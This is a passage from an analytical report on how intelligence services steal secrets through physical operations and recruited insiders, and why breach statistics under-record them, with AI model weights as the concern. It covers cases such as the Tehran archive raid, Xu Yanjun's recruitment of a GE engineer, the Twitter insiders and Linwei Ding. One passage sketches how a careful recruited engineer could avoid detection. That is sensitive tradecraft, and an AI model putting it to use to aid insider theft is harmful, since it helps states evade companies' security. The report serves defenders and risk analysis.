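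In the best-known recent physical break-in, Mossad agents entered a warehouse in Tehran on the night of 31 January 2018 and took part of the archive of Iran's past nuclear weapons programme. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the theft that April and said Israel had half a ton of material, with 55,000 pages on paper and 55,000 files on 183 CDs. David Sanger and Ronen Bergman of The New York Times, drawing on a briefing by Israeli officials, reported in July 2018 that the haul was about 50,000 pages and 163 discs. They wrote that the agents had watched the warehouse for a year, and that on the night they had six hours and 29 minutes to disable the alarms, cut into some of the 32 safes with torches and leave. Yossi Cohen, who led Mossad at the time, said in 2021 that 20 agents had taken part on the ground, none of them Israeli citizens.

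Iran called the documents forgeries, but the US government said they were authentic. Israeli officials chose which ones journalists saw. In 2021, Iran's outgoing president, Hassan Rouhani, said that Israel had stolen secrets from Iran and taken them to President Trump. The raid is therefore well established, but its details, including the exact quantities and the number of agents, come almost entirely from Israel, which had reason to make the raid sound impressive.

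Several terabytes of model weights fit on storage drives that weigh far less than the half ton of paper the agents carried out in this raid. A thief who carries out the drives avoids the trade-off between speed and secrecy that comes with sending the weights over a network. Aid reports that intelligence services have also stolen computer data this way, by taking backup disks.

A data centre is a harder target than that warehouse, which apparently had no guards for several hours each night. A data centre has staff and cameras around the clock, and thieves would need to know which of thousands of drives to take. If the developer encrypts the drives and keeps the keys elsewhere, the thieves would need the keys too. A forgotten backup in an ordinary office might be easier to steal, which makes RAND's warning about leftover copies more important.

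### How far these cases represent the rest

These operations became public for different reasons, none of which suggests they are typical. Dutch intelligence caught a GRU team that was careless with its receipts, and a more careful team would have left less evidence. The GRU published the stolen medical records itself in September 2016, under the name of a fake activist group, to embarrass anti-doping officials. Israel announced its raid to turn foreign governments against the nuclear deal with Iran. A state that stole model weights to use in its own laboratories would have no reason to publicise the theft.

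The failed operation in The Hague is unusually informative for a single failure because it exposed earlier operations that had worked. It yielded evidence of trips to three other cities, though Morenets and Serebriakov may have been the GRU's busiest travellers, so other teams that are caught may not have made as many successful trips. CCES already knew in October 2016 that somebody had hacked it, but the equipment seized 18 months later linked the GRU's travelling hackers to the hotel. A victim can therefore discover a break-in without learning that the attackers had been staying in the same hotel.

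Secrecy also limits what outsiders can infer from the few known cases. Under NSA's *Classification Guide for Computer Network Exploitation* (2015), which the press published that year, even the fact that the agency carried out "physical subversion", including close-access operations, was secret. In 1996 the House Intelligence Committee reported that the CIA directed hundreds of its employees to break serious foreign laws every day, according to a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Much of this was probably meeting and paying informants, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. But it shows that an intelligence service can break foreign laws daily while the public hears of only a few cases.

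The known targets also limit the comparison with AI. Most were governments, international organisations and militants, and none of the detailed cases concerns a company guarding a file of several terabytes. The GRU's methods would transfer easily to stealing an AI company employee's login, because the employee would use much the same hotel networks and laptops as past targets. The cases are much weaker evidence that a team could get the weights themselves out of a data centre. A state might prefer to use someone with authorised access to the building for that.

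## Human sources recruited by intelligence services

An engineer working on a company's AI models already has a badge and a login, so an intelligence service that recruits one may not need to break in. The experts in RAND's 2026 study ranked human intelligence as their top concern. Still, it is hard to know how often a state is behind an employee's theft.

Court records show in detail how intelligence services recruit employees, but not how often, because prosecutors charge only the cases they discover and think they can prove. When a state's role did become clear, investigators usually had private messages, payment records or an intelligence officer's phone, all of which employers rarely see.

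### How Xu Yanjun recruited engineers

Xu Yanjun joined China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in Jiangsu province, where he was responsible for obtaining foreign aviation technology. At his trial in Cincinnati in 2021, James Olson, a retired CIA counterintelligence chief, testified that all intelligence services recruit sources through the same steps, which they call the recruitment cycle. The federal appeals court decision in the case, *United States v. Xu* (6th Cir. 2024), describes how Xu recruited sources.

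A service first has to find people with the right access. Xu generally looked for people with connections to China, though this is not evidence that employees with such ties are more likely to agree to help. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*, he registered Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen studying in Chicago, as an overseas agent in January 2014. Xu gave Ji the names of at least nine people in America, and Ji sent back detailed background reports.

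In March 2017, David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades, received a LinkedIn message inviting him to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The sender, Chen Feng, claimed to run the university's international office. Zheng was already planning to visit family in China, so he accepted. He warned Chen that he could not discuss his work at GE or share its proprietary information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation. Before he left, he copied five export-controlled training files to his personal computer without permission.

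In Nanjing, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who posed as "Qu Hui" of the provincial science association. After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for his travel and presentation, and Xu invited him to come back whenever he liked. Many engineers receive similar offers from real universities, and Zheng could have taken part without knowing that he was dealing with spies.

Xu relied on Chinese aviation experts for technical knowledge. They met him before such visits to discuss the technology they wanted, spoke to the guests, and afterwards judged how valuable the information was and what to ask for next. Xu and his MSS colleagues also took data without consent, by hacking or copying the computers in the guests' hotel rooms while the guests were at dinner.

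The requests then grew. In January 2018, Xu asked Zheng for information about "system specification, design process". In February he asked for a list of the files on Zheng's company computer. He later asked Zheng to copy the files onto a separate drive and then bring the computer to Europe. The file list may have been the cleverest request, because it would have shown Xu what else to ask for. At an AI company, a similar list could show where researchers had left old copies of the weights.

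By this time Zheng was cooperating with the FBI, which had begun investigating his trip and interviewed him in November 2017. The government agreed not to prosecute him. The FBI then took over his side of the conversation, and GE Aviation provided a two-page document, labeled as proprietary, for Xu to receive. Zheng told Xu that GE was sending him to Europe that spring, so he couldn't travel to China. This brought Xu to a country where the authorities would arrest him.

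Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive. Police took four phones from him and a colleague. Someone remotely wiped one phone soon after the arrest, but the others contained messages about Xu's intelligence work. Investigators also found photographs of Zheng and his family.

GE's help made the trap possible, but the FBI seems to have acted first. The appeals court did not explain what drew the bureau's attention to Zheng's trip. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can help catch a foreign intelligence officer once the police are involved, but it is not evidence that GE could have noticed the approach by itself.

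A jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison a year later. The judge estimated that Xu had intended to cause a loss of about $50 million, cautiously assuming that a rival engine would take no more than 1% of GE's business for one year. The appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence. On 22 November 2024, President Biden granted clemency to Xu and Ji in a prisoner swap that brought home three Americans, according to Fox News. Xu had spent about six and a half years in custody. A long sentence may deter intelligence officers less if they expect their state to arrange an exchange.

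The investigation may also have exposed a second engineer. In November 2017, the FBI's Cincinnati office learned that Xiaoqing Zheng, who worked at GE's power division in New York state, had spoken at the same Nanjing university that summer. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, wrote that the office discovered this during an "unrelated investigation". The office, month and university all match the inquiry that led to Xu, so the FBI may have found him only because it was already investigating someone else who had given a talk there. A jury later convicted this second Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and he received 24 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*.

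### The malware in Suzhou

The same provincial branch of the MSS also used employees to help its hackers. In October 2018, US prosecutors announced charges against two of the branch's officers, several hackers and two employees of a French aerospace manufacturer, which the Sixth Circuit later named as Safran. The company was developing a jet engine with an American partner and had an office in Suzhou, in Jiangsu province.

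According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, an MSS officer gave malware to one of the employees, Tian Xi, who put it on a company computer on 25 January 2014. A month later, foreign law enforcement told the company that it had malware on its systems. The other recruit, Gu Gen, who was head of IT and security at the Suzhou office, warned the conspirators on 26 February. That day, two of them arranged the deletion of an internet domain that linked the malware to one of their accounts.

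No jury has heard the charges against Tian and Gu, but prosecutors presented evidence about the operation at Xu's trial. It showed that Xu had recruited insiders at the office and targeted a French employee who often travelled there. He had one of the recruits plant malware on the employee's work computer, hoping to reach the company's network in France. He later ordered the malware destroyed and monitored the cover-up. The Justice Department dated Xu's instruction to plant the malware to 2013, whereas the earlier charges dated the infection to January 2014. Both dates can be right if planning took several weeks.

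An investigator who had only the infected computer would have seen an ordinary hack. The same group used phishing emails and booby-trapped websites against other companies that made parts for the engine, so there was no obvious reason to suspect that a colleague had infected this machine by hand. One of the people the company would naturally have asked to investigate was working for the attackers.

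An AI developer has to worry about more people than the few who can read the weights. Someone who can plug a drive into the right laptop may be enough to let an intelligence service's hackers in. A recruited member of the security team could be more useful to the service than a researcher, because that person hears about an investigation as soon as it starts.

### The engineer at Iran's enrichment plant

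Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, may also have depended on a human source, though here the evidence comes from journalists rather than a court. When researchers discovered it in 2010, people immediately wondered how it had got into the plant's control systems, which had no internet connection.

In September 2019, Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and the Mossad. Their intelligence sources said the engineer posed as a mechanic for a front company and entered the plant several times in 2007. He collected information that helped the developers adapt the malware to the plant's equipment. He then delivered an early version of the malware, either by plugging in a USB drive himself or by infecting the system of someone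 who would carry it inside.

Modderkolk gave a different account in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant in January 2024. He identified the man as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer living in Dubai who died in a motorcycle accident in January 2009. In this version, the malware entered the plant with water pumps that van Sabben had helped install. Ralph Langner, a specialist who analysed Stuxnet's code, objected that a water pump could not carry the malware.

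In both accounts, Dutch intelligence ran a source who got into the plant. The accounts differ on his nationality and how he delivered the malware, and no government appears to have confirmed either one. The main claim is plausible and comes from several people, but the details are much less well supported. Researchers around the world studied Stuxnet's code for years, but the code alone could not have identified him. The first detailed report of him came nine years after Stuxnet's discovery, from people who had been told about the operation.

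### Two employees at Twitter

Saudi Arabia's operation at Twitter used employees who could already see the data, so it did not need malware. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, joined the company in 2013 to manage its relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa, so meeting powerful Saudis was part of his job. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024) describes how one of these relationships developed.

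In June 2014, Abouammo arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Binasaker first asked for help getting the prince's account verified, which was a routine request. In December they met in London, where Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch that Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption, and Binasaker later emailed Abouammo a file about it.

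Between then and February 2015, Abouammo repeatedly used an internal tool to view the account's confidential details, including its owner's email address and phone number. That February, Binasaker sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Two more payments of $100,000 arrived after Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015. He told the FBI that he left partly because of "mounting pressure" from Saudi contacts, so the relationship seems to have involved pressure as well as money.

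Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on what he looked up, though there was plenty of circumstantial evidence. The jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five others. He received 42 months in prison. The appeals court upheld the convictions but threw out the sentence.

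In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought one of the charges against Abouammo in the wrong place, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) reported. The charge concerned a fake invoice he had created upstairs in his Seattle home while FBI agents waited below. The ruling doesn't weaken the evidence that he worked for Saudi Arabia.

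Before Abouammo left Twitter, he introduced Binasaker to a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, who met Binasaker in May 2015 and then repeatedly accessed the @mujtahidd account too. When Twitter questioned Alzabarah about this, he fled to Saudi Arabia with his family and found a job at the prince's foundation. The New York Times later reported that Twitter had received a warning about Alzabarah in late 2015.

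Twitter's logs recorded all of these lookups, and many companies could not produce such a record. But Abouammo's job included handling complaints from influential users about impostors, and one of the accounts he looked up was under suspension for impersonating a Saudi official. From the logs alone, Twitter would have had trouble telling whether he was helping an important user or spying for one. The bank transfers and the watch were the evidence of spying, and Twitter had no access to his father's account in Lebanon.

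### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

The most prominent case at an AI developer involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. A judge decided that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to help the Chinese state. For several months before that decision, it had looked like the first proven case of economic espionage involving AI.

From the spring of 2022, Ding copied text from internal Google documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, over roughly a year, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

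The files covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. The announcement does not mention model weights, which would have been too large for Ding's method. The method did suit technical knowledge that might help a thief run or reproduce a model.

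While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

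Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven economic espionage counts against the engineer, Ding, for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand. Much of the argument was about dates, because prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in April 2023, while their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023.

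Chhabria also saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". That intent is very different from taking the government's orders. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that US prosecutors had proved theft but not a state's involvement.

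On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that he is appealing. That month the United States imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on a Chinese investment firm and three related entities. The sanctions don't show that a state directed Ding, because the law behind them covers any foreigners who take part in or benefit from serious theft of American trade secrets, as described in VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

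Ding was most likely a lone insider with commercial partners in China. The public evidence fits a man who wanted to get rich from his employer's designs, and nobody has produced evidence of a recruiter, a payment from an intelligence service or a list of requests like Xu's. An acquittal does not rule out state involvement, since a criminal court demands far more certainty than a security chief needs.

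State involvement can be hard to prove even when a state owns the accused company. In July 2026, the US government dropped a 15-year-old case against the Pangang Group companies mid-trial, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Prosecutors had accused the Chinese state-owned group of scheming to steal DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Prosecutors can drop a case for many reasons, so the decision isn't evidence that the accusation was false.

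Officials can also see state involvement where there is only an ambitious engineer. Ding would have counted as a state case in a tally of economic espionage verdicts in the spring of 2026, but no longer by that autumn.

### North Korean workers on the payroll

Investigators have counted large numbers of one kind of state-backed insider, the IT workers whom North Korea places in foreign companies under stolen identities. These workers apply for remote jobs, pass the interviews and connect through "laptop farms", where a local accomplice keeps the employer's laptops running so that the workers appear to be in the right country. Several specialists told Verizon that some of these workers were among their employers' best new staff.

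Verizon estimated that the workers had used about 15,000 possible stolen identities, and that a typical worker used three to five at a time. That implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, which Verizon describes as the low thousands, with considerable uncertainty. It could not count the victim companies directly because companies don't have to disclose that they hired one of these workers.

Most of the activity investigators uncovered was meant to earn money for North Korea through ordinary salaries. Some security companies suggest that the workers also give the country's hackers access, but Verizon did not have enough data to confirm this. Other researchers have found the workers applying for AI jobs. This may only be because AI jobs pay well, but the scheme shows that a state can get people hired at many companies at once.

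A company has a better chance of catching these workers than of catching someone like Abouammo, because they use false identities, which an employer can test by checking documents, references and the worker's face. One worker may hold several jobs, and one laptop farm may serve many workers, so a single police raid can expose workers at companies that suspected nothing. The scheme also needs a steady flow of salaries to bring in much money, so the workers keep producing evidence for as long as it runs.

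A patient service can place someone who has none of these weaknesses. Ji, the student who wrote background reports for Xu, joined the US Army in May 2016 through a programme for foreigners with valuable skills such as fluent Chinese. He planned to become a citizen and obtain a top-secret clearance. He really was a student and a recruit, so a check of his documents would not have found a false name. The FBI used an undercover agent to catch him, and Ji offered to photograph aircraft carriers for the agent.

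The thousands of North Korean workers can't be used to estimate how many real employees work for other intelligence services. There are so many of them because the scheme earns more with every job, and investigators can count them partly because they all hide in the same way. A service that wants one company's weights might need only one or two people.

### What a quiet source would leave behind

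In almost every one of these cases, something outside the employer's normal monitoring either exposed the source or revealed the state.

| Case | What first exposed it | What linked it to a state |
|---|---|---|
| GE Aviation | An FBI inquiry into an engineer's trip | Xu's messages, arrest and phones |
| Suzhou office | A warning from foreign law enforcement about malware | Evidence about Xu's instructions to his recruits |
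| Natanz | Journalists' sources, years after researchers found Stuxnet | The same sources |
| Twitter | Questions about Alzabarah's lookups and a warning to the company | Gifts, payments and emails from a royal adviser |
| Google | Google's own detection of the copying | Nothing that satisfied the judge |
| North Korean workers | False identities and police investigations | US government advisories and court filings |

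Google's detection of Ding's theft is the main success for an employer here, but Ding was an unusually weak opponent. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding copied files for about a year and kept them for months afterwards. A trained handler would presumably have told him not to use a cloud account in his own name, and not to talk to investors about Google's technology while he still worked there.

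The known cases also involved mistakes that careful people could avoid. Abouammo accepted money by bank transfer and repeatedly opened the same user's account. Xu took his phones with him when he left China to meet a man who was cooperating with the FBI. If he had stayed in Nanjing, American prosecutors might have charged him but could not have put him on trial, and much of what the public knows about his methods would probably have stayed secret.

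A recruited engineer at an AI company might make none of these mistakes. The intelligence service would pay them in cash during family visits abroad and ask for very little. The engineer would open only files that their work requires, describe from memory where the company keeps its weights and which colleagues can access the weights, and once plug a drive into a machine. The company's records would show ordinary logins, some holiday and perhaps, much later, a malware infection of unknown origin. Investigators who found the malware would probably record a hack, as they might have done in Suzhou.

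A source who personally copied the weights would be easier to notice because the files are so large. The company might discover the theft and even identify the account responsible. But investigators would need the source's private messages, evidence of payment or a confession to learn whether a foreign service had asked for the theft. If the source left the country before being arrested, as Alzabarah did, they might get none of these.

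## Why breach statistics rarely show these operations

Malware planted by a recruited engineer can enter breach statistics as an ordinary hack if investigators see only the infected computer. Many other operations never enter the statistics. The published figures would therefore look much the same whether intelligence services altered servers, sent teams to hotels and recruited engineers fairly often or hardly ever, so finding out which is true requires other evidence.

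### How a case reaches Verizon's data

In his appendix to the Verizon report, Martin-Vegue lists four conditions for an attack to appear in the data. The attack has to succeed, someone has to notice it, the case has to be available to a contributor, and the record has to meet Verizon's standards. The NSA's Syrian operation, in which an altered device gave the agency a way into a telecoms network, would probably not have met several of these conditions.

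The operation succeeded, unlike the GRU's attempt in The Hague, which Dutch officers stopped before the team got into the OPCW's systems. But for it to appear in breach data, someone at the Syrian company would also have had to notice the tampering. The beacon stayed silent for months, and nothing in the NSA's account suggests that anyone found it.

Even if a Syrian engineer had found the implant, Verizon would have recorded it only if the news had reached one of its contributors. These are mostly security companies, insurers and public agencies, and a Syrian state company had little reason to call any of them. A few contributors, such as the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, could plausibly pass on spying cases. The FBI also contributes, but through its Internet Crime Complaint Center, not its counterintelligence staff. Verizon acknowledges that its data is more likely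 to include publicly disclosed breaches than classified ones.

An incident must then be recorded in enough detail, normally at least seven details across 34 fields. Verizon waives that minimum for confirmed breaches, but every case needs at least one known category of action, such as hacking or malware. It must also have taken place in the year the report covers, which for the 2026 report ran from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. The NSA's account dates from June 2010 and became public in May 2014. A case that surfaces so late would miss the headline figures for its own year and could at best enter the older data behind Verizon's trend charts.

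Victims can often keep this kind of theft quiet. According to Verizon's *2020-2021 Cyber-Espionage Report* (2020), spies mostly take trade secrets, internal documents and classified material, which may not trigger the reporting duties that apply to personal data. Verizon concluded that espionage is under-reported and may be much more common than its data shows. Model weights are more like trade secrets than personal data, so their theft may also go unreported.

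A hypothetical example shows how these filters combine. Suppose victims notice every ransomware attack, 20% of those attacks reach a contributor, and 90% of the resulting records have enough detail. The data would then include 18% of ransomware attacks. Suppose also that victims notice only 20% of hardware implants, 10% of those reach a contributor, and half of the resulting records have enough detail. The data would then include 1% of implants, making ransomware look 18 times as common, relative to implants, as it really is.

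Verizon's margin of error, 0.9 percentage points for its full set of breaches, reflects the sample's size and does not account for some kinds of case being more likely to enter the data than others. Changes in collection can also shift the shares. For the 2026 report, Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware gangs and large public extortion and espionage campaigns. The share of breaches involving insiders fell from 18% to 12%, and the share that Verizon classes as privilege misuse fell from 7% to 3%. Insider breaches may have become less common, but adding many ransomware cases would reduce their share even if they had not. Verizon warns that ransomware may be over-represented.

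Verizon's analysts are also suspicious of odd results. They "think horses, not zebras", because a unique finding is more likely to come from something mundane, such as a data collection mistake. That is sensible with 22,000 breaches, most of them committed for money. But by the same reasoning, an analyst who saw a single report of an altered server would have good reason to doubt the report before suspecting tampering.

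### What the coding leaves out

A case that passes these filters can still lose the detail that made it unusual. Verizon codes each case with VERIS, a shared vocabulary for recording who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and what harm followed. One of its seven action categories, "Physical", covers deliberate threats that involve "proximity, possession or force". Open Risk Manual's *Physical Action* gives theft, tampering, snooping and sabotage as examples, so the category could include an intercepted router or a break-in.

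Coders can also record such cases under a category other than "Physical". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to MITRE, publishes a mapping between VERIS and ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. It matches Wi-Fi intrusion to the "Hacking" category, with "Other" as the route. For a device that someone plugs into a network, the Center suggests "Hacking" through physical access, plus a separate code for hardware tampering. A count of only "Physical" cases could miss both types of operation.

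Recruitment is harder to capture because it has no code of its own. A careful coder could enter a state-affiliated outsider and an employee as joint actors, then record bribery under "Social" and the employee's theft under "Misuse". But a record that listed only an insider who misused access would also be valid under Verizon's rules. Coders often know little even about the insider. About 2,700 breaches in the 2026 report involved insiders, but Verizon could identify the kind of employee in only 1,000 of them. A motive of "Espionage" doesn't imply a state either, because Verizon also uses it for employees who take data to a competitor.

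One known case shows how a breach record can miss the cause. When the French manufacturer with an office in Suzhou learned in 2014 that it had malware on its systems, it could reasonably have recorded an unknown outsider, malware on an office computer and an unknown route in. Evidence from Xu's phones and trial later showed that Chinese intelligence officers and two employees were involved. By then, correcting the record would have meant reopening a malware case more than four years old.

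The Canadian anti-doping centre could have recorded more in 2016, including an outside attacker and a stolen login, but it did not yet know that GRU officers had broken into the Wi-Fi of a Lausanne hotel. Even after the Dutch seized the evidence, a coder who followed the Center's translation would have recorded the hotel break-in as Hacking by an "Other" route. That entry would be accurate but too general for anyone to use in counting travelling teams.

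Verizon treats "unknown" as unmeasured and leaves those values out when it calculates percentages. This is normal practice, but it understates hidden operations if they are concentrated among the unknowns. Suppose 60 of 100 breaches have a known cause, and none of those 60 involved an implant. If five of the other 40 did, the reported figure would be 0% when the true figure is 5%.

Verizon's 2020 espionage report covers 1,580 espionage breaches recorded over seven years. Of these, 90% involved malware, 2% misuse and 0% physical action, which after rounding means fewer than eight cases. The 0% is misleading as a measure of how rarely spies act in person, because Verizon defined this group as espionage through unauthorised access to a network or system, and coded every spy in it as an outsider. An engineer who copied files with a valid login would normally have been counted in a different group,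 even if a state was paying for the files.

The same data include bribery, which made up 1% of the social actions in the espionage group and 3% of those in all breaches, according to Verizon's *2020–2021 Cyber-Espionage Report* (2020). That is roughly a dozen espionage cases and perhaps 140 overall. The data can therefore include some cases of corrupt employees, but the published summary does not show who bribed them.

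### What other collections record

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed, up from 8% a year earlier, so the company sees a good deal of state hacking.

In 52% of Mandiant's investigations, the victim was first to detect the intrusion. Outsiders warned the victim in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%. Ransomware gangs have to do that to get paid, but spies don't. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before discovery, compared with 122 days for espionage. The true figure for espionage is probably higher, because the data exclude intrusions that nobody has found.

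Evidence of how attackers got in also disappears when a breach is discovered late. BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that hackers install on network equipment and similar devices, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, while many companies keep logs for only 90. In a typical case, the logs from the first 300 days would be gone. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), these devices also have little storage and can't run ordinary security tools, so investigators may find few traces. Nothing suggests that anyone delivered BRICKSTORM by interdiction. But if someone had altered a router before delivery, investigators who arrived a year later would have trouble ruling out a remote break-in.

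Mandiant's ranking of entry routes, in which exploited software flaws come first at 32%, has the same limitation as Verizon's. It covers only investigations in which Mandiant could identify the route, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. SecurityWeek reports that insiders accounted for 14% of compromises in Mandiant's work on cloud systems, but that figure doesn't separate recruited employees from disgruntled ones.

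MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists public examples of attack techniques, but very few for these operations. *Hardware Additions* (2018), which covers devices that attackers physically connect to a network, has one example, a group called DarkVishnya that planted cheap laptops and similar equipment. According to the entry, public references to real attackers using this method are "scarce", although many professional testers use it. *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) describes tampering with hardware before it reaches the customer and has no examples. *Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) has two, both by APT28, the GRU group behind the hotel operations.

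The zero for hardware tampering is too low, because the NSA's own newsletter describes the practice. MITRE also recognizes that it is possible. The catalogue's parent entry, as copied in Y-Security's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise*, lists "shipment interdiction" among its methods. The two Wi-Fi examples don't count operations either, since a single entry for APT28 covers everything that group has done with open Wi-Fi, regardless of the number of hotels.

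ATT&CK was also slow to add these methods. MITRE created the Wi-Fi entry in February 2025, more than six years after the GRU indictment and three months after Volexity's report on the hackers who joined an office's Wi-Fi through a neighbour's computer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Adversary-in-the-Middle* (2024) added an entry for fake Wi-Fi networks only in September 2024, and that entry's one example is again APT28. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense considers VERIS's "Physical" actions out of scope for ATT&CK because the catalogue covers how outsiders attack computer networks, so the low counts in ATT&CK are partly a result of what MITRE set out to collect.

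Lists built from espionage prosecutions would record which state a source worked for, a fact that VERIS treats as optional. To convict Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, for example, prosecutors had to prove that he worked for Saudi Arabia. The lists would also show recruiters, payments and requests for particular files. But they would miss every source whom the authorities never identified or quietly turned into a double agent, and their totals can change when a judge throws out a verdict, as in Ding's case. They would include few interdictions, because an altered server rarely leads to a suspect whom the authorities can arrest.

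Security companies' public reports are another common source, and researchers have measured one of their biases. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) compared commercial reports with those of independent research centres. Of 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to activists, charities or other parts of civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject, according to Cybers Guards. Most of the independent centres' reports focused on such threats.

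The researchers argue that companies investigate for clients who can pay and publish what helps them sell. They say the reports serve as advertising as much as intelligence, and that the result is a "truncated sample" of what attackers do. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that public reports may miss a significant part of the activity that threatens an organisation.

*A tale of two cybers* supports the view that state operations are under-recorded, but only indirectly. It found that security companies prefer to report sophisticated threats to prominent victims, and a state attack on a leading AI developer would fit that description. A company that found a spy's implant in an AI server would therefore have a strong commercial reason to publish, unless its client objected. The study is still relevant because its numbers changed greatly depending on who collected them. Companies that sell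 software for monitoring computers are well placed to find malware, but not to detect a conversation between an engineer and a recruiter.

### How long the known cases stayed hidden

The cases with reasonably clear dates show how late such operations tend to become public. The table gives the time from the first known step until the public learned of the intelligence service's method, even if the victim had noticed a breach earlier.

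| Operation | Began | Became public | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugged typewriters in Moscow | October 1976 | March 1985 | 8 years 5 months | Counterintelligence, then the press |
| Source at Natanz | 2007 | September 2019 | About 12 years | Leak to journalists |
| Infected conference disc | 2009 | February 2015 | About 6 years | Forensic firm |
| Altered equipment in Syria | June 2010 at the latest | May 2014 | At least 3 years 11 months | Leaked document |
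| Malware in Suzhou | January 2014 | October 2018 | 4 years 9 months | Counterintelligence |
| Devices sold to Hezbollah | About 2014 | September 2024 | About 10 years | The perpetrator |
| Employees at Twitter | December 2014 | October 2018 | 3 years 10 months | Leak to journalists |
| Hotel Wi-Fi in Rio | August 2016 | October 2018 | 2 years 2 months | Counterintelligence |
| Hotel Wi-Fi in Lausanne | September 2016 | October 2018 | 2 years 1 month | Counterintelligence |
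| Approach to a GE engineer | March 2017 | October 2018 | 1 year 7 months | Counterintelligence |
| Archive raid in Tehran | January 2018 | April 2018 | 3 months | The perpetrator |
| Hire car in The Hague | April 2018 | October 2018 | 6 months | Counterintelligence |
| Neighbour's Wi-Fi in Washington | February 2022 | November 2024 | 2 years 9 months | Forensic firm |

The dates for the Washington case come from CyberInsider, which reports when Volexity detected the intrusion, and from the publication date of the article by Koessel and colleagues.

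Seven of the 13 operations stayed hidden for more than three years. If Verizon's current reporting calendar is applied to all 13, only the Tehran raid and the failed attempt in The Hague became public before the end of the reporting year in which they began. Contributors to Verizon's report can learn of a case before the public does, but forensic firms revealed only two of the 13. Those firms, Kaspersky and Volexity, are not listed as contributors to the 2026 report.

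Counterintelligence services revealed six of the cases, for reasons such as putting suspects on trial or embarrassing Russia. A service that would rather watch a foreign spy or feed them false information has a reason to stay silent. The perpetrators revealed two other cases, one by blowing up the devices and the other by holding a press conference.

The table contains only operations that became public, so it can't show the typical delay. Some operations may never become public. Recent ones are also under-represented, because an operation that began in 2022 could appear only if it came to light by 2026. Only one of the 13 operations in the table began after April 2018. Services may have become more cautious since then, but even if they hadn't, many of their recent operations would still be secret.

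### Rare or unrecorded?

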